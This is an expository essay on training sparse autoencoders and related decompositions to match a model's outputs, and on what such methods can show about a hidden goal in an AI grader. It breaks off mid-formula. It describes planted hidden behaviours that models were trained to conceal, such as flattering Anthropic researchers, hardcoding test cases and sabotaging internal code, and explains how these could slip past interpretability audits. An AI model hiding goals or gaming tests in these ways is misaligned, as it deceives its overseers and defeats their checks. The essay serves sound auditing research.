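# Decomposing neural networks to match behaviour rather than activations, and what this can show about absent goals

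## What must be shown before a goal can be called absent

Mechanistic interpretability is machine learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Engineers design how a network learns, but the learning itself sets the network's billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read those weights the way a programmer reads code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess.

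Most of this work tries to find something in a model, such as the part that tracks sentiment, but an auditor often needs to show that something is absent. Language models that grade other models' answers are now standard, and according to *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), almost all research on their biases looks only at how the grades change when the inputs change. Suppose an auditor suspects that one of these graders has a hidden goal, such as favouring answers from models made by its own developer. Thousands of test gradings with no sign of favouritism might only mean that the tests never met the conditions that trigger it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours of this sort and trained them not to reveal the behaviour when asked. One of the 14 behaviours is to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone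 else normally, so an auditor who never poses as an Anthropic researcher would see an ordinary model.

The auditor examines the model's internals, hoping to conclude something like "this model contains no mechanism that favours its own family". Such a claim of absence needs much more support than most interpretability results do.

### Activations, dictionaries and what they leave out

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for every token. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, the main activation has 768 numbers. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

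A neuron (a single entry of an activation) usually stands for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network tracks more features of its input than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the effect in tiny networks with five features to store in only two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were common, but stored more than two when they were rare. The stored features then interfered with each other somewhat, which does little harm because rare features seldom occur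 together. Because of superposition, an auditor can't simply check the neurons one by one.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard attempt to undo superposition. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here b is a constant offset, each d is a fixed direction of length one, and each f(x) is the strength of that direction on the input at hand, never negative and usually zero. One entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its strength, is a latent. A latent is something the autoencoder has learned and a feature is something the model uses, and whether the two coincide is much of what the field argues about. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for computing the strengths so as to minimise

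‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the dictionary fails to reproduce. The second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of latents in use per token. Bricken and colleagues used dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). This training is local because the loss compares activations only at a single layer.

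Some error always remains. To learn whether it matters, researchers replace x with x̂, run the remaining layers, and compare the model's outputs before and after. One measure is the KL divergence between the two output distributions. If P(t) is the original probability of token t and Q(t) the new one, the KL divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(t)·ln(P(t)/Q(t)), in nats. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. Another measure is the increase in cross-entropy, which is how much worse the model predicts the token that actually came next in real text. The KL divergence is stricter for an auditor, because better predictions of some tokens can cancel worse predictions of others in the cross-entropy.

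Ablation tests one part of a network at a time. The experimenter removes a latent or a direction, by setting it to zero or by replacing its value with the one it has on an unrelated text, and observes the effect on the output.

### Same activations, same outputs, same computation

A decomposition can match the original network in its activations, its outputs or its computation. Matching one of these is weaker evidence of matching the others than it seems.

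Local training optimises for matching the activations. If the match were exact, later layers would receive their usual inputs and the outputs would be unchanged. But even an exact match wouldn't show that the parts mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reproduce every activation with a single latent by giving every point in the space its own entry, which would teach us nothing. Realistic dictionaries can instead miss most of the directions that make up the activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, the most common present in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they trained explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of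 them common ones. A goal that is rarely active would be among the directions missed.

A decomposition is functionally faithful if the model assigns the same probabilities with it in place as before. How close is close enough depends a lot on the measure. A common one is the percentage of the damage from setting the whole activation to zero that the dictionary avoids. The GPT-4 dictionary of Gao and colleagues scores 98.2% on this measure, yet with the dictionary inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing budget. Zeroing the activation damages a model so badly that almost any replacement scores well by comparison, so an auditor should care about the 10% figure instead.

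A decomposition is mechanistically faithful when it matches the model's computation, producing the same outputs in the same way. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) warn in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that matching outputs does not guarantee this. A dictionary trained on outputs might use a transformation in a later layer that the original model never uses, or uses for something else, and so reach the right probabilities through a different computation. This matters because a goal concerns why the model gives a particular grade. One grader might mark an essay highly for its argument and another because its style matches a favoured author's. If the favoured author also wrote the best essays in the test set, the two graders' marks would agree every time.

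### Two directions

The direction with the most variance in a model's activations can have no effect on its output. Suppose the grader's activation at some layer has only two directions, at right angles to each other. The value along direction A is +10 or −10, equally often, which gives a variance of 100 but has no effect on the output. The value along direction B is +0.1 or −0.1, with a variance of 0.01, and it decides the verdict. At +0.1 the model outputs "pass" with a probability of 99.3%, at −0.1 it outputs "fail" with the same probability, and at zero the two verdicts are equally likely. This example can be used to compare two dictionaries that each keep one direction perfectly and drop the other.

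| Dictionary | Variance explained | KL divergence from the original outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps A, drops B | 99.99% | 0.65 nats |
| Keeps B, drops A | 0.01% | 0 |

The grader does no better than chance with the dictionary that explains nearly all of the variance, while the dictionary that explains almost none of it fully preserves the grader's behaviour.

Local training keeps the wrong one. For a value of size c along some direction, the loss (c − f)² + λf is lowest at f = c − λ/2, or at f = 0 once λ exceeds 2c. The latents for B therefore switch off once λ passes 0.2, while those for A stay on until λ reaches 20. Between those values, the trained dictionary represents A but not B.

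Real models contain directions much like A. In GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues took the direction of greatest variance before layer 10 and replaced its value, at every position after the first, with its value from other texts. This changed the outputs by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other of the 30 directions with the most variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much such a dominant direction distorts the scores. In the middle layers of ten language models, a single direction held between 70 and 99.9% of the variance. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Unlike with A, the models do use this direction, to mark tokens that absorb spare attention, but the arithmetic is the same. When one direction holds a share w of the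 variance and the dictionary reconstructs it accurately, the overall score understates the error elsewhere by a factor of about 1/(1 − w). That factor was roughly 890 for Qwen, and it is 10,001 in the two-direction example.

Matching outputs and ignoring activations may not be enough for an audit, because a finding of "no effect on the output" covers only the texts that were tested. Suppose A records whether the answer under review came from the developer's own model, and a later layer reads A only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Ablating A changes nothing on ordinary text, so a dictionary trained on outputs can omit A and still match them. The locally trained dictionary, though wasteful, would have preserved this evidence.

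### The absence claim as a chain

Elhage and colleagues recognised early on that to say a certain kind of circuit does not exist, an auditor has to make a claim about all of the network's features, and so needs a way to list them all. They also noted that "there is no deception feature" would be the wrong claim to aim for, because a model that represents the world will also represent bad behaviour. The grader, for instance, needs some representation of favouritism to mark down a biased reference letter. The auditor wants to deny that anything about who wrote an answer feeds into the grade for this hidden purpose.

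Spelled out, the argument for that denial has four premises.

1. The listed parts account for the grading behaviour.
2. Whatever the list leaves out does nothing relevant to it.
3. Both of these hold on every input that matters, including inputs nobody has tried.
4. Someone has read every part correctly, so that none of them is the goal under a harmless label.

If all four are true and none of the parts is a mechanism for favouring the developer's models, then there is no such mechanism.

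The premise that the usual scores come closest to measuring is that the parts account for the behaviour, although a low KL divergence supports only the functional version of it. A good average score does little to support the completeness claim, which is about the leftover. In the two-direction example, losing B worsens the score by 0.65 nats. A leftover that did this damage in one grading out of 10,000 would add only 0.000065 nats to the average. One of the locally trained dictionaries that Braun and colleagues made for GPT-2 small raised the cross-entropy by 0.145, more than two thousand times as much. A goal could be hidden in that error without anyone noticing. The error also affects the model's output. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the error of dictionaries for Gemma 9B, a Google model, into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict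 and a part that it can't. Both parts contribute to the rise in cross-entropy, roughly in proportion to their size.

Behavioural testing already struggled to support the premise about all inputs, and decomposition alone does not remove the difficulty, because researchers also train and score dictionaries on samples of text. For a blind test of its own audits, Anthropic trained three saboteur models that delete data or break code when its staff use them internally, and generally behave normally elsewhere. Checking a decomposition only on ordinary web text might miss the inputs that trigger the sabotage. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) also argue that weights created as a side effect of superposition complicate the step from explaining one output to explaining a model.

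Calling a goal absent requires reading the network's parts correctly, which can fail in practice. One of the AuditBench models writes fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. A sparse autoencoder surfaced a direct clue, a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the AI agent conducting the audit kept asking generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Plausible labels don't guarantee a correct reading either. When Korznikov and colleagues held parts of an autoencoder at or near random values, its latents still scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 after full training.

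Finding a goal requires none of this, because one confirmed instance is enough, even if most of the model is unexplained. Sheshadri and colleagues had an investigating agent audit a model with a planted scepticism towards AI regulation. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs when it could only converse with the model, and in 8 when it also had a sparse autoencoder. It used latents about AI governance and criticism of government to decide what to ask, and the model's answers then confirmed its suspicion. This finding would hold even if the autoencoder had missed nine tenths of the model's features.

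Failing to find a goal does not by itself show that it is absent. On the model that flatters Anthropic researchers, neither the sparse autoencoder nor any other tool that looks inside the model helped the agent. An auditor who concluded from this that the behaviour was absent would have been wrong. The agent found it with a tool that made the model write the user's side of conversations, where the model produced users claiming to work at Anthropic. With this tool the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A claim of absence can be no more certain than its least certain premise, and doubts about the premises add up. An auditor who is 90% sure of each of the four premises, and treats them as independent, can be about 66% sure that all four hold.

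### The methods on offer

Several families of methods are meant to provide better parts for this argument than plain local training does. End-to-end training fits the dictionary so that inserting it leaves the model's final outputs unchanged, and Braun and colleagues found that it needs less than half as many latents per token as local training for the same performance. Gated autoencoders, from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), estimate separately whether a latent is active and how strong it is. Matryoshka autoencoders are trained with nested dictionaries, so that a small set of latents must give a passable reconstruction on its own before larger sets add detail. Transcoders are trained to reproduce a layer's computation from input to output, whereas autoencoders only reconstruct an activation. Weight decomposition splits the network's weights, rather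 than its activations, into components that add up to the original weights, with the aim that any given token needs only a few of them.

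## Training a sparse autoencoder on the model's outputs

Local training measures error in the activation, so a large direction that has no effect on the output counts for more than a small one that determines it. In May 2024, Braun and colleagues tried measuring error in the model's output instead, using GPT-2 small and a much smaller model trained on simple stories. Few people now train sparse autoencoders exactly as they did, but later output-based methods build on their loss functions.

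### Three losses

The baseline is the local loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …). The end-to-end loss drops the reconstruction error and puts the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities, with and without the dictionary inserted, in its place:

KL + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The third loss adds a penalty for disturbing the layers that come after the dictionary. If the dictionary sits at layer l of a model with L layers, and x_k and x̂_k are the activations at a later layer k without and with the dictionary, the loss is

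KL + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …) + (β/(L − l))·(sum of ‖x_k − x̂_k‖² over the later layers)

This downstream term leaves out the dictionary's own layer, so the dictionary can still drop whatever later layers ignore.

Each training step needs two passes through the model. In the first, the model processes a batch of text, and the training code stores its output probabilities and (for the third loss) its later activations. In the second, the dictionary takes x, computes the strengths of its latents and adds up their directions to give x̂. The remaining layers run on x̂ and produce a second set of probabilities. The code then computes the loss and works backwards through those layers to find how to change each dictionary weight to reduce it. The model's own weights stay frozen. An earlier method, codebook features, also had to retrain the model to get adequate performance, so its codebooks described a model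 that had been altered to suit them.

For their main experiment, Braun and colleagues placed dictionaries of 46,080 latents before layer 6 of GPT-2 small and trained them on 400,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They picked one dictionary of each type to compare, choosing ones that increased cross-entropy by similar amounts. A latent counts as live if it is active at least once in 500,000 tokens.

| Training | L0 | Live latents | Cross-entropy increase |
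|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream term | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Local training also does worse when the dictionaries are equally sparse. With L0 at roughly 40 for all three, cross-entropy increased by 0.228 for local training, 0.099 for end-to-end training and 0.124 for end-to-end training with the downstream term. The counts of live latents are weaker evidence, because Braun and colleagues could lower them for any of the three losses just by raising the learning rate.

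On one A100 GPU, the layer-6 dictionary took 4 hours 45 minutes to train with the local loss and about 11 hours 20 minutes with either of the other losses. Across the layers tested, those losses took 2 to 3.5 times as long as the local loss. The extra compute does not explain the better results, because local training did not noticeably improve with twice as much text or a dictionary two thirds larger.

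### The same outputs by another route

The end-to-end loss doesn't require the later layers to work as they normally do, and in the experiment they worked differently. The purely end-to-end dictionary at layer 6 moved the activations at every later layer much further from the originals than the locally trained dictionary did, even though both raised the cross-entropy by the same amount.

The latents also depended on the random seed, which sets the dictionary's initial weights and the choice of training texts. Retraining with a new seed gave nearly the same L0 and cross-entropy but quite different latents, whereas dictionaries trained locally or with the downstream term were similar across seeds. This dependence on the seed is a serious problem for an audit, because the auditor could get two different dictionaries for the same grader with equally good scores. A finding that no latent favours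 the developer's models might hold for one dictionary and fail for the other.

Some of the divergence is harmless. GPT-2 rescales each activation to a standard size before a layer reads it, so a dictionary can shrink its output, and with it the sparsity penalty, with little effect on the final probabilities. At layer 6, the end-to-end dictionary's outputs were on average only 31% as long as the original activations, compared with 92% for local training. But the shrinkage gives later layers more relative influence, because they still add their own results to the activation at full size. A vector of length 1 is a tenth as long as an activation of length 10, but about a third as long if the dictionary has shrunk that activation to 3.1. When Braun and colleagues corrected for size, the match improved a lot, but the end-to-end dictionary's match was still the worst.

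A real detour can arise with the two-direction grader. Its log-odds of "pass" are 50 times the value along direction B, so a value of +0.1 gives log-odds of 5, or a probability of 99.3%. Suppose the layer that reads B would also multiply anything along a third direction, C, by 500, although the grader's own activations have no C component on the training texts. A dictionary can then get every verdict right by writing either ±0.1 along B or ±0.01 along C. The KL divergence is zero either way, but the sparsity penalty is ten times smaller for C. End-to-end training therefore favours latents for a direction that the grader never uses, and the auditor would then interpret those latents.

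The downstream term penalises this detour, because later activations then contain C, which should be absent, and lack B. Suppose the next layer passes all three directions on unchanged, and the squared error there has weight β. If λ is small enough for the outputs to match almost exactly, the best dictionary still sends about half of the verdict signal along C when β is 10λ, and about a tenth when β is 50λ. This share keeps shrinking as β grows but never reaches zero.

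Direction A, which has a large variance but no effect on the verdict, returns to the dictionary at a much lower β. Its latents become active once β exceeds λ/20, because leaving A out adds 100β to the average loss. Braun and colleagues accept this drawback, noting that the extra term may lead the dictionary to learn latents that matter less to the model's behaviour. This could help an audit, since A might be the dormant record of who wrote the answer.

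In GPT-2 small, the downstream term reduced the errors at later layers almost to those of local training, while the trade-off between L0 and cross-entropy stayed about as good as with the pure end-to-end loss. But before layer 10, the dictionary trained with this term poorly reconstructed the direction of greatest variance, which hardly affects the output. After the first token, its reconstruction of this direction had a correlation of only 0.26 with the true values. The locally trained dictionary had a cluster of 593 latents pointing away from this direction, while the dictionary with the downstream term had only 2 latents in that cluster. Braun and colleagues set β to 0.05 at this layer, against 2.5 at layers 2 and 6, and say they did not explore other weightings. Whether dormant evidence like A survives may well depend on β, which they did not choose with an audit in mind.

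### The Goodhart objection

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how much it raises the cross-entropy. One objection to training on almost the same quantity is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Braun and colleagues reply that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of the network's performance, so it is right to optimise for that directly.

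The latents were also tested for interpretability, which was not a training objective. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and another model used the description to predict when the latent would be active. Among dictionaries with a similar cross-entropy increase at layer 6, latents trained with the downstream term scored 0.10 higher than locally trained ones. This is only weak evidence that they are more interpretable, because partly random autoencoders also do well on automated interpretability tests.

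*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) used a harder test. Karvonen trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and compared them on SAEBench, a set of practical tasks that use latents. One task is to remove a spurious correlation from a classifier by ablating the latents responsible. Another is to change one fact about a city in the model, such as its location, without affecting others, such as its language. Dictionaries trained end-to-end from the start did notably worse on these and some other tasks than other dictionaries with similar cross-entropy scores.

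Karvonen suggests two possible explanations for this result. The first is that end-to-end training has to process texts in order, so the tokens in a batch are related, which Karvonen suspects harms the latents. Larger batches should then help, but in a related experiment, raising the batch size from 2 texts to 32 made only minor differences. The second is that the end-to-end latents may be truer to the model's computation but more tangled, and so score lower on the benchmark. This is possible, but it is less convincing because the purely end-to-end latents of Braun and colleagues were not stable across seeds.

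I would not take any of this as a reason to ignore the outputs.

A narrower form of the objection holds, because a good output score no longer helps to tell a faithful dictionary from an unfaithful one once the dictionary has been trained on the outputs. The auditor then has to rely on measurements that the training did not target.

### A short finetune

Full end-to-end training requires more additional compute than the extra passes alone. With local training, a team can run the model only as far as the layer of interest, store the activations, and reuse them for many dictionaries. End-to-end training allows none of this. For six dictionaries at a model's middle layer, Karvonen estimates that the extra passes multiply the compute needed for activations by 4, running the whole model doubles it, and the lack of reuse multiplies it by 6, for a total of up to 48 times as much.

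Karvonen's alternative is to train locally and switch to a mixed loss for the last 25 million tokens:

½·(‖x − x̂‖² + α·KL)

For every batch, the training code sets α to the squared error divided by the KL divergence. If the squared error is 2 and the KL divergence is 0.01, α is 200 and both terms of the loss equal 2, so a 1% improvement in either counts the same. The total also stays on the scale of the original loss, so a sparsity penalty chosen for local training still roughly works. Without such a rule, α would need tuning for each model and layer, because the ratio between the two errors varied from 50 to 1,000 across them.

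The finetune used 25 million tokens, 0.5 to 10% of a typical training budget, and closed 20 to 50% of the cross-entropy gap between the original model and the model with the dictionary inserted. On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen tested dictionaries that keep only the K strongest latents for each token. The finetune matched or beat full end-to-end training at K = 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time, but fell short at K = 20. At K = 160, even purely local training did about as well as full end-to-end training. The advantage that Braun and colleagues found therefore seems to matter most when a dictionary uses few latents per token.

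The reconstruction term is still needed in such a short run. When Karvonen finetuned on the KL divergence alone, the cross-entropy was almost the same, but the reconstruction error was significantly worse.

The finetune appears to correct a simple error. Karvonen got more than half of the improvement from a rank-2 update to the dictionary, which changes its weight matrices along only two directions. Other light corrections, such as a small extra layer after the dictionary, gave similar gains, and combining them with the finetune added almost nothing. This suggests that much of the gap comes from a systematic error common to many inputs. Correcting that error makes the dictionary more accurate on ordinary text, but this improvement is poor evidence that the dictionary has gained the missing latents for something rare, like a goal active in one grading out of 10,000.

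### Adapting the model to the dictionary

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) changed the model instead of the dictionary. They inserted a trained dictionary, kept it frozen, and trained small corrections to the model's weight matrices. Each matrix W became W + AB, where A and B are smaller matrices. If W is 2,000 by 2,000 and the rank is 64, A and B together have 256,000 trainable numbers, compared with 4 million numbers in W. They trained the corrections to minimise the KL divergence between the output distributions of the adapted model with the dictionary and the original model without it.

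Adapting the model on 15 million tokens closed 30 to 55% of the cross-entropy gap for public dictionaries of Google's Gemma 2 models. On Gemma-2-2B, the adapted model took 12 hours to reach a cross-entropy that an end-to-end dictionary needed 243 hours to reach, although on Llama-3.2-1B the end-to-end dictionary eventually reached a lower cross-entropy. Adaptation helps most when several dictionaries are inserted at once, as an audit of more than one layer would require. Inserting seven dictionaries into Llama-3.1-8B raised the cross-entropy to 7.83 nats, and adaptation reduced it to 2.78.

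It is less clear which model an audit would then describe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research normally studies a frozen model and that changing it may be unacceptable for some purposes. They argue that inserting a dictionary already changes the model, and that adaptation brings it closer to the original. On average it does, although predictions got worse on 37% of tokens. The activations after the dictionary moved slightly closer to the original ones, so there was no sign of the detours that Braun and colleagues feared.

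All of this evidence also comes from samples of text. If a trigger phrase makes the original grader favour its own family, but never occurs in the 15 million tokens, training doesn't ensure that the adapted grader responds to it in the same way. An auditor could correctly conclude that the adapted grader doesn't favour its own family, while the original still does in deployment.

The problem goes away if the developer deploys the adapted grader with the dictionary left in, because the audit then describes the model in use. Later layers would receive only what the dictionary's latents pass on, so there would be no reconstruction error at that layer that could contain a hidden goal. The auditor would still have to interpret the latents and explain the layers on either side. The grader would also perform somewhat worse. With the dictionary inserted, the adapted Gemma-2-2B scored 45.8% on MMLU,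 a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 49.3% for the original model. The loss was smaller for the 27-billion-parameter version, which scored 71.3% compared with 72.1% for the original.

### Output-based training on larger models

The short finetune is now one of several options in large releases. *Gemma Scope 2* is a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained these dictionaries on reconstruction error, then finetuned a few of them with Karvonen's loss, adding a setting for the relative weight of the KL term. Their evaluation doesn't include separate results for the finetuned dictionaries. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the same kind of finetune can also improve transcoders.

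Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, applied output-based training to every layer of a seven-billion-parameter model at once. They wanted to explain only what changed when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was fine-tuned to reason at length. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Hu and colleagues put Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MLPs into the reasoning model and trained a small transcoder beside each one to supply the difference. This would suit an auditor who trusts an earlier version of the grader and only needs to know whether later training added a goal.

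When up to 28 layers are replaced, a dictionary at one layer can learn to compensate for errors at another, so the full model could give the right outputs even if no single replacement layer matched the original. Ruling this out directly would mean testing all 2²⁸ (about 268 million) combinations of original and replacement layers. Hu and colleagues approximated this with "bridging" losses. At each training step they picked a layer at random, took the activations there from one model, ran them through the remaining layers of the other, and penalised the KL divergence from the original outputs. They did this in both directions, alongside the usual KL and reconstruction terms.

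When Hu and colleagues trained without the bridging losses, the activations still matched closely, but swapping only some of the layers made the outputs diverge much more. So a replacement layer can closely match the original activations and still work poorly with the original model's other layers. With the losses, swapping some layers always did less damage than swapping all of them, which is evidence that the replacement layers were not compensating for one another's errors.

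The replacement model predicted the outputs well with very few latents. Without transcoders, its most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 28.5% of the time. With an average of only 0.1 active latents per layer and token, that fell to 13.6%, and with 10 it fell to 9.2%. Retraining the MLPs gave 8.5%. Small errors still built up over long answers. A version with 1.4 active latents became repetitive in 8.3% of its answers on reasoning benchmarks, compared with 0.2% for the reasoning model. The transcoders also leave out whatever fine-tuning changed in the attention parts, so the audit would miss a goal stored there.

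In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), after an initial round of training, only the last layer's transcoder learns from the output distribution. Each earlier transcoder learns to predict the next layer's active latents, under a tighter limit on how many latents it may use. In this stage, the earlier transcoders are connected to the model's behaviour only through the later ones, so an omission could spread backwards. If the last transcoder has no latent for some information, this stage doesn't train the earlier ones to keep it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) tests end-to-end transcoders under conditions that differ from their training.

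### Choosing a variant

Local training followed by the short finetune is the sensible default for exploring a model. It takes little more compute than local training alone and gives most of the benefits of full end-to-end training, except with very sparse dictionaries, where a longer run on the mixed loss may be worth the extra compute. Training on the KL divergence alone is hard to justify for any audit because the latents change with the seed. Adapting the model makes sense when the developer will deploy the adapted version. An auditor who replaces many layers at once should include something like the bridging losses.

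The choice of reconstruction term also matters when claiming that a goal is absent. Karvonen's loss penalises errors at the dictionary's own layer, so the dictionary keeps a large direction like A even if no later layer uses it on the training texts. With the downstream term, the dictionary keeps A only to the extent that later layers carry it forward, and only if β is high enough. Neither term ensures that the dictionary keeps a direction that is both small and dormant, because leaving it out adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error and nothing to the KL divergence until the trigger appears. The auditor would therefore have to get the trigger into the training texts.

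The short finetune also helps an auditor who keeps a copy of the dictionary from before it. Latents that were strong in that copy and faded during the finetune carry information the model has but hardly uses on ordinary text. If one of these latents tracks which developer's model wrote an answer, the auditor should look for prompts where it affects the grade.

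## Gated and Matryoshka autoencoders: which errors they remove

Gated and Matryoshka autoencoders each fix a problem with local training. In their standard form they still learn to reproduce the activation at their own layer, so they keep local training's bias towards large directions. Gating corrects the strengths of latents, which the usual sparsity penalty makes too small. Matryoshka training mainly corrects gaps in coverage, where a latent for a general concept does not activate on some cases of that concept. The gaps matter more for an audit, because an auditor will often want to infer from an inactive latent that a feature is absent.

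### Shrinkage and the gate

The sparsity penalty in local training lowers a latent's strength from the true value c to c − λ/2, an underestimate called shrinkage. A strength of c would reproduce the value perfectly with the same number of latents active. Every active latent loses the same amount, so the percentage error is largest for weak ones. At λ = 1, a value of 10 comes out 5% too low and a value of 1 comes out 50% too low. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a standard dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma-7B, with an L0 of 21, produced reconstructions about 18% too small overall.

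The encoder, which computes the strengths, has to decide whether each latent is active and then estimate how strong it is. Only the decision needs a sparsity penalty. A gated autoencoder therefore computes two numbers for each latent:

p = w·(x − b) + g

m = eʳ·w·(x − b) + h

The latent's strength is m if both numbers are positive, and zero otherwise. Here w is a learned direction, b is the dictionary's constant offset, and g, h and r are single learned numbers. Because both formulas share w, gating adds only two numbers per latent. Separate directions for the two paths performed slightly worse in a test on a one-layer model. The shared direction also makes the pair equivalent to a single formula in which the strength is zero up to a threshold and then jumps, so an auditor reading such a latent can't tell a weak signal from none.

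Training the gate takes some care. A gate is either open or closed, and a tiny change to its weights almost never changes which, so the training algorithm gets no gradient to follow. The loss gets around this by using the value p directly:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(sum of the positive p) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

The last term is an auxiliary loss. It measures the error of a second reconstruction, x̂_gate, which uses the positive values of p as strengths. This pushes the gate open for latents that help reduce the error. The second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the dictionary's directions so that the penalised values can't distort the directions. In the example with c = 1 and λ = 1, p settles at ½, which is too small but still positive, so the gate opens and the unpenalised m supplies the correct strength of 1.

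By the same arithmetic, the value p falls to zero at the same λ as an ordinary latent's strength, so gating does not prevent the loss of a direction. In the two-direction grader, a gated dictionary would keep direction A with accurate strengths but still lose direction B, which decides the verdict.

In experiments on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, gated dictionaries removed shrinkage almost entirely where the researchers measured it. At many sites they matched the loss recovered of standard dictionaries with half the L0. Loss recovered compares the damage to predictions from using the reconstruction with the damage from zeroing the activation. Gated dictionaries take up to 50% more compute per training step, so the researchers gave the standard dictionaries 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. Part of the gain may still come from how L0 was counted, because standard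 dictionaries tend to have many barely active latents that raise L0 but contribute little. A simple cut-off might have removed these latents.

Fixing shrinkage accounts for only a small part of the improvement. When the researchers froze a standard dictionary's directions and learned only a rescaling and a shift for each latent, shrinkage disappeared but performance improved only a little. The rest of the gain seems to come from better directions. It is uncertain whether these are also easier to interpret. In a blinded study, raters scored latents 0, 1 or 2 for interpretability, and gated latents averaged 0.13 higher than standard ones, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

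### How a general latent goes silent

A latent can have an accurate strength when it is active and still fail to activate when it should. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced one cause to features that form a hierarchy. In their spelling example, the feature "starts with S" is present whenever the token "short" appears, but it is also present with other tokens.

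Suppose the two features are directions at right angles, each with a value of 1 on the token "short". Ideally, the dictionary would use two latents here, one per feature, with strengths that add up to 2. But training can lower the loss by changing both latents. The latent for "short" turns to point halfway between the two directions, and the latent for "starts with S" stops firing on "short". One latent with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, now reproduces the activation exactly. The reconstruction error is still zero, and the sparsity penalty is 29% lower. The "starts with S" latent now means "starts with S, except for 'short'". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

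Feature absorption can be produced in a toy dataset with four features and a dictionary of four latents. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, more general feature, the general feature's latent stopped activating whenever the specific feature was present. The dictionary still recovered the two unrelated features.

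The same thing happens in language models. In a public dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one latent is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", which the model can spell correctly. A latent for variants of the word "short" is active instead. Its direction overlaps only about a fifth as much with the "starts with S" direction, but it is about five times as strong on this token, so it supplies a similar amount of spelling information. Ablating it had a far larger effect on the model's spelling answer than ablating any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from this latent's direction, ablating what was left no longer had a significant effect. So the model was still using the general feature, even though the latent named after it was at zero.

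To measure how common this is, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a token's first letter from the activation, then looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but for which none of that letter's latents activated. Such a token counts as absorbed if ablating one other latent, which points partly along the probe's direction, does much more damage than ablating any of the rest. Absorption appeared in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was worse in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it doesn't count cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the general latent activates too weakly.

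Absorption can produce a false negative in an audit. Suppose the grader's dictionary has one latent for answers by the developer's own models and another for code by those models. Absorption would keep the general latent at zero on code. If the grader favours its own family only on coding questions, ablating the general latent there will change nothing, since it is already inactive. The code latent would carry the signal, but its strongest examples would all be code, and someone might well label it "Python with long comments".

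Gating does not help, because its penalty also falls when one open gate can replace two.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders make absorption costly. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the activation without the rest. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the chosen sizes are m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the loss is

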